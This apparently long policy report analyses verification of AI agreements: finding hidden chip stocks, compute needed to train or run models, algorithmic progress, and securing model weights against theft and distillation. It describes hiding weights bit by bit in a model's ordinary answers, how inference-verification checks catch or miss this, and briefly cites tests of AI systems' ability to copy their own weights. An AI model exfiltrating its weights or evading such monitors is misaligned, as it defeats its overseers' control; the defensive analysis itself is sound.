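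In practice, detection methods tend to fail together. A state that hides its cluster in a steelworks both conceals it from satellites and disguises its power draw. Customs records and sellers' invoices may both derive from one forged document. The table lists whistleblower programmes and interviews as separate layers, but both depend on the same employees, so a government that frightens them into silence weakens both.

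One can represent this by supposing that half of possible hidden clusters belong to careful builders and half to careless ones. Each method has a 5% chance of finding a careful builder's cluster and a 55% chance of finding a careless one's, so its average chance of success is still 30%. In the most extreme case, all five methods depend on a single circumstance, so they succeed or fail together.

| How the methods fail | Chance of finding a real cluster | Suspicion after finding nothing |
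|---|---|---|
| Independently | 83% | 4% |
| Mostly against careful builders | 60% | 9% |
| All together | 30% | 15% |

In the middle case, nearly all the remaining suspicion concerns a careful builder, because five methods would almost certainly have caught a careless one. If the government repeats the five methods and again finds nothing, its suspicion therefore falls only from 9% to 7%. Under full independence, it would have fallen from 4% to below 1%. The money would be better spent on a sixth method that the careful builder has not prepared for, even if that method is worse on average than the other five.

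If the five methods are independent and each also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a state with no hidden cluster still has a 23% chance of setting off at least one. A government that again starts from a 20% suspicion and gets one or more alarms should then put the probability of a real cluster at about 48%, which is ample reason for a challenge inspection but poor grounds for an air strike.

The calculation also assumes a cluster large enough for each method to have a 30% chance of detecting it. For two servers in a garage, that chance might be 2%. Five methods together would then have less than a 10% chance of finding the servers, and a search that found nothing would only lower the estimated probability that they exist from 20% to about 18%.

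## How large a leftover stock must be to matter

Failing to find two servers in a garage matters only if somebody can do serious harm with so few. Nuclear inspectors had to decide whether small amounts of missing plutonium mattered, and they agreed on an amount whose loss they must not overlook.

### Significant quantities of nuclear material

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

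Inspectors also have to notice a loss in time to respond, an aim known as timely detection. The IAEA estimates that a thief could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It therefore plans more frequent checks for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume the thief has already built the processing plant and tested every other part of the bomb.

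An advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The values are partly a convention, but the physics used to set them has not changed since.

The equivalent for AI is the smallest stock of chips a holder would need to train or run a given model within a given time. Training and running need separate figures because the stocks they require differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

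### How long a stock takes to train a model

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another. Meta reached about 40% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation each H100e contributes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

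| Stock | Training run, FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 10²² | 9 days |
| 16 H100e | 10²³ | 90 days |
| 16 H100e | 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 111,000 H100e in one place | 5 × 10²⁶ | 65 days |

MIRI's draft treaty would leave at most 16 H100e unmonitored, and Epoch AI converts the chips missing from Megaspeed to 111,000 H100e. The times double if the holder trains with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic", and get 7.3 days for the first row and 2 years for the third.

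To relate these totals to real models, analysts use a rule of thumb. Training a language model takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Two of the six produce the model's guess, and four work out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

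6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Sixteen H100s would need about eight years for that. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ is 150 times larger still.

The 16-chip limit gives much less protection against someone who starts from an existing model. Further training, called post-training, can add skills to a finished model or remove its safeguards. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training on models that predate the treaty, but 16 H100e could do that much in three months. Memory limits the size of model they can fully retrain, since ordinary training needs around 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the corrections and their running averages. Sixteen H100s could therefore retrain all the weights of an 80-billion-weight model, but not a trillion-weight one. Common methods that train only a small set of added weights need far less memory.

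### A significant quantity for training

Turning the formula round gives the number of chips that would break a given training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in four proposed agreements, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. If a holder has 90 days before anyone can respond, the amounts are:

| Training limit, FLOP | Proposal | Stock that reaches it in 90 days |
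|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 160 H100e |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,600 H100e |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 160,000 H100e |

The thousandfold spread reflects disagreement about which models are dangerous. Nobody can predict what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will be able to do, so the drafters chose limits according to how much risk they were willing to accept. All the stocks in the table are minimums, because developers normally make many smaller test runs before a large one, and because the calculation, like the IAEA's, assumes the holder already has the data, code and staff.

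A lower limit is safer only if someone can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can detect most sites of about 10,000 H100e when the owner is not trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. In one open test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP requires finding sites of a size that investigators have found before, while a limit of 10²⁴ requires finding sites about one-sixtieth the size of a 10,000 H100e site.

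Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a single cluster. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰. If the caps refer to 8-bit operations, they correspond to 5,000 and 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the lower cap would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at the higher cap about ten months. Speed caps work like the IAEA's conversion times, by giving inspectors longer to notice a violation.

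A count of the world's chips that is off by only one per cent could miss enough of them to matter. One per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, enough to exceed even the 10²⁷ limit in 72 days. No public count is nearly that accurate.

### Why scattered chips achieve less

The 65-day figure for Megaspeed's missing chips assumes that one holder has all of them in one place. If a hundred buyers had 1,110 H100e each, each buyer could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 65 days, but none could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The smaller run is about the size of the one behind gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that anyone can already download.

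Pooling chips over long distances is difficult because their copies of the weights must stay in sync. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own batch of text, calculates a small update to the weights and shares it with the other groups before they all start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips exchange these updates several times a second. For a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, each exchange is a terabyte. Links inside a data centre can carry that much, but a one-gigabit internet line would take more than two hours. The chips would be idle for nearly all of that time, so utilisation would fall from 40% to almost nothing.

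Data movement eventually limits training runs even at a single site, because adding chips to a run increases the data they must move every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, three-month runs become inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is far more than a leftover stock could supply.

Newer training methods need less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects them to let large cloud companies spread a run over several sites, and to let volunteers train models together over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, internet-based training is technically feasible at frontier scale and is growing about 20-fold a year, but its developers are unlikely to get enough chips to reach that scale this decade. A state that already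 has many chips in several places would not face that obstacle. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, because several clusters of 5,000 chips may matter in combination. An authority should treat the total computing power of scattered stocks as an upper limit on their combined training capacity, and expect the actual capacity to be lower, with the gap shrinking as the methods improve.

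### Running a stolen model on sixteen chips

Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-weight model of one terabyte and leave 280 gigabytes for the conversations in progress.

The spare memory limits how many people can use the model at once, because the chips store intermediate results for every token of a conversation. The amount they store varies a great deal with the model's design. Suppose software takes up 80 gigabytes, leaving 200, and each conversation needs 2 gigabytes, enough for 20,000 tokens at 100 kilobytes each. The chips can then hold 100 conversations at once.

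Speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can read the weights, which they must do for every new token. Sixteen H100s read about 54 terabytes a second in total, so they could in theory read a one-terabyte model 54 times a second. If they reach 25 in practice, each of the 100 conversations advances by 25 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. The cluster would produce 2,500 tokens a second, or more than 200 million a day.

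One copy of the model on sixteen chips could therefore serve about 100 people at once, or keep 100 automated agents running continuously. If each user spends about 15 minutes a day waiting for answers, and use is spread evenly over the day, the same cluster could serve some 10,000 people, or probably a few thousand if they all worked office hours. These figures are rough, but even if they are five times too high, the cluster would still be useful to a criminal group or a small agency. A stock of 111,000 H100e could run nearly 7,000 copies and handle about 700,000 conversations at once.

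A limit of 16 H100e therefore does almost nothing to stop someone from running one stolen model. Lowering it to 8, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would not help much either. Engineers often round weights to half a byte each, which loses some accuracy but lets the trillion-weight model fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory in a single eight-chip server.

Scher and colleagues explicitly designed the limit to stop training before anyone produces a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. They accept that controlling the use of such a model would take more invasive measures. The limit makes sense if the treaty comes into force before such a model exists. If one already exists and someone has copied it, the significant quantity for running it is sixteen chips or fewer, at least until newer models and better defences erode the model's value. The threshold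 rises into the thousands of chips only for harms that need many copies running at once, such as automating the work of a large organisation.

### What failure and age do to a stock

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a hidden stock stays dangerous. Chips wear out much faster. Little public data exists on how fast, but Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, and traced 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost in a year at that pace. Many chips work again after a restart or a repair, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower.

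Even if 9% of the chips failed each year, a stock of 111,000 H100e would still have about 69,000 after five years, and a training run that took 65 days on the full stock would take about 105 days on what remained. A sixteen-chip cluster would lose three or four chips during a 2.5-year run, which would then take about 2.8 years. A holder without spare parts would do worse, since one broken network switch can leave many working chips idle.

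Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at "only a few years", but most owners retire their chips for economic reasons. According to Scher and Thiergart, new chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as those of the year before, so after four years a new chip does more than six times as much work for the same electricity. A cloud company will then replace its old chips. Someone who cannot buy new ones has a strong reason to keep the old ones running, and may also buy those that the cloud company discards. It may therefore take a long time for a leftover stock to age out.

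### How fast algorithms improve

While the chips wear out, researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. The same chips can therefore do more each year, if their holder can learn the new methods. Two-thirds of the remaining chips would have to fail every year to cancel a threefold annual improvement.

Estimates of how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of capability is falling differ widely. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that it fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. This covers pre-training, the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares this with two similar figures, a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 times a year based on the falling prices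 of open models. These two figures add only limited support, because the first is a guess and the second infers efficiency from prices.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates a factor of about 6 per year. It places models and tests on a common scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test.

The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimate includes post-training, and it measures how little compute a later developer needs to match what a leader has already done. Such a developer can use the leader's published methods and also train on the leader's outputs (distillation).

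A model can do well on a test without matching an older, larger model at other work, which would inflate any estimate of progress based on test scores. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one commenter thought 60× was too high, but thought 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress because it leaves out distillation and post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence suggests the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and that changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

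The choice of rate has large consequences. Take a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and ask how many H100e could match it in 90 days:

| Annual improvement | Today | After one year | After two years | Falls below 10,000 H100e after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 160,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 160,000 | 27,000 | 4,500 | 19 months |
| 16× | 160,000 | 10,000 | 630 | 12 months |
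| 60× | 160,000 | 2,700 | 45 | 8 months |

The last column uses the size below which outsiders find sites hard to detect. The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast because it extends a rate from two or three years of test scores to a level of capability that few developers have reached. But an authority that relied on the 3× row would probably be too optimistic. The holder of a leftover stock is a follower who can read published research and download open models, and the 3× estimate leaves out much of what helps followers.

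The right rate also depends on what the holder can obtain. Epoch AI suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, which developers often keep private. A holder without access to good data and the outputs of leading models would progress more slowly. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), with reducing the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would cut the 160,000 H100e in the table to about 22,000 without warning.

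Better algorithms also make very long runs pointless, and Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. The owner of sixteen H100s would need 30 months for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, the quickest way to get an equally capable model is to wait 11 months and then train for 11, which takes 22 months in total. The later run would use only about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP and so stay below the treaty's prohibited level. Scher and colleagues propose to ban research that advances frontier AI, and to let the treaty's technical body lower the limits, because better algorithms would otherwise allow more capable models every year under a fixed limit.

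### Absolute capability and distance behind the frontier

A stock of chips can train more capable models every year and still fall further behind the leading developers. Suppose a holder's chips match those used to train today's best model, algorithms improve 3-fold a year for everyone, and leading developers also increase their training compute 4.1-fold a year, the average since 2010. After two years, the holder can train a model that would take 9 times as much compute to train with today's algorithms. For the leaders, the multiple is about 150, which puts the holder some 13 months behind.

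Which measure matters depends on the harm. An authority worried about weapons should plan around absolute capability. If a model above a certain level can help an amateur make a biological weapon, that help is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere, unless those models also improve the defences. An authority worried about the balance of power should look at the gap, because being 13 months behind may be a serious handicap in a contest between intelligence services or armies.

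If the leaders stop advancing, others can close the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.7 months. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, because deterring a secret advance then costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. A leftover stock with no new supply would not grow like this, but better algorithms would still shorten the time its holder needs.

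### How often inspectors would have to look

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days. A holder who withdrew 111,000 H100e the day after an update could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the next update. A register alone is too slow for stocks of that size, which is a good reason for the draft's requirement of continuous on-site monitoring.

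The IAEA distinguishes such an abrupt diversion from a protracted one, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity. Frequent checks help most against abrupt diversion, while a protracted one may show up only in the accounts for a whole period. If a company hid 3,000 working H100s over a year by writing them off as broken, it could use them together to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days.

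Checks have to become more frequent as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, an equally capable model that took 65 days to train on 111,000 H100e would take 22 days on the same stock a year later. At 6-fold, it would take 11 days, which is close to the time the IAEA allows for turning plutonium metal into bomb components.

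## Copies of model weights: what can be limited when they cannot be counted

Inspectors can account for every chip in a country and still miss a copy of a model's weights on a drive in someone's desk, because a register of chips does not list the files those chips could run. An authority that wants to control weights first has to define which files it means, because people who obtain a model often alter it.

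### What counts as a copy

A copy of a model is a file, or set of files, from which a computer can restore exactly the same weights. An encrypted file counts if its holder also has the key. Half a file does not count, but two people with one half each have a copy between them.

Several other things resemble a copy. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot that developers save during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, but its weights are different. A *fine-tuned descendant* is the finished model after further training, perhaps to teach it law or to remove its safeguards. A *compressed version* has the same weights rounded to fewer digits, which can halve the file size with little loss of ability. A *distilled imitation* is a separate model trained on the original's answers, and it contains none of the original's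 weights.

Whether a rule on "the model" covers these depends on how its drafters identify the model:

| Item | Rule naming the exact file | Rule covering anything made from the weights | Rule based on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint | No | No, because it came first | If it is capable enough |
| Fine-tuned descendant | No | Yes | If it is capable enough |
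| Compressed version | No | Yes | If it is capable enough |
| Distilled imitation | No | Doubtful, because it derives only from answers | If it is capable enough |

A rule that bans an exact file is the easiest to check. Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and an inspector can compare it with the banned file's hash. But this rule is also the easiest to escape, because changing a single weight changes the hash completely.

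A rule that covers a model's descendants is harder to evade. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an inspector who has the original can often recognise a descendant by comparing the weights. The weights of a model trained to imitate the original show no such resemblance, so the inspector has to look for evidence of its origin in its answers or its developer's records. A rule based on capability avoids the need to establish origin, but it requires reliable tests and also covers models built independently.

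*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds set by the organisation holding them. The standard is a preliminary draft by a task force drawn from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Its definition is workable for a company protecting its own models, but an authority could not use it against an outsider, who could set a threshold that no model passes.

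### Why copies have no balance

Accounting for chips works, within limits, because a chip that enters one store must have left a factory or another store. For copies the sum would be:

copies in existence = recorded copies made + unrecorded copies made − copies deleted

Nothing limits the number of copies, because copying a file uses only a little electricity and some space on an ordinary drive. The original stays intact, so nothing is missing when someone does a stocktake. Copying need not leave a record either, since someone who controls the machine can switch off its log or copy the weights from a backup that has no log.

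Lawful copying would also hide an extra copy. A developer that serves the public may have thousands of copies in its chips' memory at once, and the number changes whenever an engineer starts or stops a server.

The developer can still limit where the weights exist unencrypted, how many people can access them, and how fast data can leave. These limits reduce the opportunities to copy the weights, but only until the first copy gets out, and they don't show how many copies exist.

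### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of these limits uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) drew on interviews with some 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a system could probably stop, and adds its measures to those of the level below:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of limits on copying |
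|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with copies monitored across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines, and software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and encryption that continues during use |
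| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. Their views on the highest ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop anyone to believing that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore reflect informed judgement rather than measured probabilities.

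Storing the weights in fewer places reduces the risk of theft because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one storage site, and that the sites are independent. The chance of losing the weights within a year is then about 10% with five sites and 64% with fifty. RAND likewise says that excellent security around one copy achieves nothing if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

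Encryption protects weights on drives and cables, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues would allow decryption only in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only approved code on chips that resist tampering. Today's hardware falls short of that. According to their draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips do not design them to withstand physical attack. A cloud company's technician with the right equipment is therefore harder to keep out than a hacker.

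RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement is smaller if most researchers run experiments on the weights through software that doesn't let them copy the file.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

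The third limit is the only one that works without identifying the thief. The time a theft takes over a network is:

time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief can shorten the transfer by first rounding the weights from one byte each to half a byte:

| Speed of the outgoing line | 1 TB | Compressed to 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
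| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

At the top transfer speed, the file is gone before the night shift ends, while at the lowest a security team has weeks to notice. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap on outgoing data built into hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker takes over all the software.

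A cap also restricts legitimate use. At 1 Mbit/s, a site can send out about 31,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. A sixteen-chip cluster running a trillion-weight model might produce 2,500 tokens a second, so about 200 H100s would fill the line. Text compresses far better than weights do, and compressing it tenfold would raise that number to about 2,000. This may be enough for a company's own researchers but is far too little for a public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps, some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective and damaging. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

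*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests one way to ease the conflict. The most capable model would run under the tightest cap and send only very short answers to questions from a less capable model outside, which would write the full text for the user.

Limiting how much data can leave over a network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The draft standard makes this harder to police because it requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, so guards will sometimes see a drive leave for a legitimate reason. The requirement might also make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

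### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public AI service has to send out a lot of data, and an attacker who has taken over its servers can hide the model's weights in that data. For example, when the model could equally well write "big" or "large", the choice can carry one bit. Over billions of words the bits add up to a file, and each answer still reads normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting weights hidden in a model's answers by repeating the calculation. A language model picks each token partly at random, but its software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can rerun an answer and check whether the model would have chosen the same tokens. Small rounding differences between machines cause some mismatches even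 without tampering, so an attacker can hide data only in mismatches that could pass for rounding differences.

On a model with 30 billion weights, the largest tested, the check reduced the hidden data an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. For a one-terabyte model on a service sending 1,000 gigabytes a day, the calculated time for a theft rises from about one day to more than 200. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models and covers only this route, so the check would not detect the theft of a backup, for example.

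A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), adds a statistical test that operators can check after every answer without the risk of a false alarm growing over time. The test quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed, but some who knew it escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits a token, leaking a terabyte takes about 270 trillion tokens. If an attacker controlled all of a service's servers and stayed undetected, that would take nine months at a trillion tokens a day, or 27 days at ten trillion. The largest services therefore need the strictest checks. Even a slow leak can quickly carry out something small, such as an encryption key.

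### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI promised to do more to prevent theft of the model, with an emphasis on the encryption around its weights. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Theft of such a model from the laboratory is a danger long before customers can use it.

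Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as keeping the company's existing protections on all its models and requiring security against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and cites RAND's SL4. This recommendation is weaker than a promise, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. A later revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company also limits outgoing data.

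These statements list measures, which are poor evidence of how a system would hold up against a determined intelligence service. Practice has also lagged behind the frameworks on at least one basic measure. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the draft standard's first author, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, which is not allowed at SL2 or above on RAND's scale. The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

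### Known leaks and suspected thefts

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but the requests had little effect, as one would expect from the Shadow Brokers case.

In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described the file as a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2. Because the leaked file was compressed, a rule naming Mistral's original file would not have covered it. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

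Both leaks are known because the leakers published the files. A spy would keep stolen files secret, so the small number of known thefts is weak evidence of how many have occurred.

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that one successful theft by China could erase the American lead. The Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026), noted that few cases of stolen weights are known, and that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately. The fact that Khanna had to ask suggests that companies share little of this information with the legislators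 who oversee the subject.

An AI system might also copy its own weights out of authorised hands. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that success rates on its tests of the skills this would require had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

### Distillation: taking the ability without the file

A developer who cannot steal a strong model can imitate it through distillation, which means sending it many prompts, collecting its answers and training another model to produce similar ones. If the strong model also shows its reasoning, the other model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude.

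In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA said that six companies based in China had carried out large-scale distillation attacks on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

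There is reasonable evidence that people have tried to extract abilities from American models by collecting their answers. Anthropic has published prompts from such campaigns, including one that posed as a debugging session and told Claude to reproduce its reasoning word for word. It is much harder to establish how much these answers contribute to what Chinese models can do. A November report by the chairmen of two House committees attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report draws partly on classified briefings, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), so outsiders can check only part of its basis. Chinese developers also do original research, and no public measurement separates the effect of that research from the effect of extraction.

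Companies commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the South China Morning Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Chinese and other models to generate early training data for one of its own. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* (2026) reports that the House committees object to distillation through fraudulent accounts, through proxy networks or in breach of a service's terms. On that view, the objection is to how the developer obtained the answers, so one of two identical imitations could be acceptable and the other not if only one developer had permission.

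A cap on outgoing data offers almost no protection against distillation, because the distiller needs little data and requests exactly what the service sells. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes of text, 1/250 the size of a one-terabyte weights file. Even a 1 Mbit/s line could carry that in nine hours.

Developers therefore watch for suspicious customers. Anthropic has banned accounts, blocked the addresses of particular organisations and made its models summarise their reasoning, which gives distillers less to imitate. But a distiller can buy conversation records from people who used the models for ordinary purposes, and monitoring accounts will not identify those people as distillers.

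Know-how can leak in even smaller pieces. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it, which would be a considerable sacrifice for a research laboratory.

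### How much one hidden copy adds

The value of a stolen model depends on what its holder could have had anyway. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, the lag that Epoch AI estimates, a thief's advantage lasts roughly:

advantage = open-weight lag − time the theft takes

If an open-weight model of similar ability appears four months after a model's release, a thief who takes the model on release day has an advantage of at most about 122 days. Over a 1 Gbit/s line, copying a one-terabyte model leaves nearly all of that time. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 93 days and leaves 29, or 76 if the thief compresses the file first. Below about 0.76 Mbit/s, the open-weight model would be available before the uncompressed file had finished arriving. A modest cap on outgoing data is therefore more useful when open models are close behind, because it needs to delay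 the thief only by months.

The sum can understate the advantage. Developers finish training a model, and often use it internally, well before release, so a thief who steals the weights early gains that time too. The lag is also an average over many tests, and open models may be slower to match the particular ability that worries an authority. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, says its model still trails the top American models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

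The lag also varies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If distillation has helped to shorten the lag since then, successful measures against distillation would lengthen it again, and each stolen copy would keep its value for longer. A government that cracks down on either distillation or theft should therefore expect more effort to go into the other.

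A hidden copy of a closed model adds little to the danger of a particular kind of attack if open-weight models can already help someone carry it out. If only the closed model can help, anyone with the copy and the dozen or so chips needed to run it can get that help without the developer's monitoring. The added danger lasts until an open model can give the same help or defenders remove the opportunity for the attack.

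### Whether to contain weights at all

Supporters of containment begin with the fact that a release cannot be undone, and Özcan and colleagues stress that users can then cheaply train away a model's safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights can respond to abuse. When Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons work, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). It could not have done either if the customers had been running the model on their own machines.

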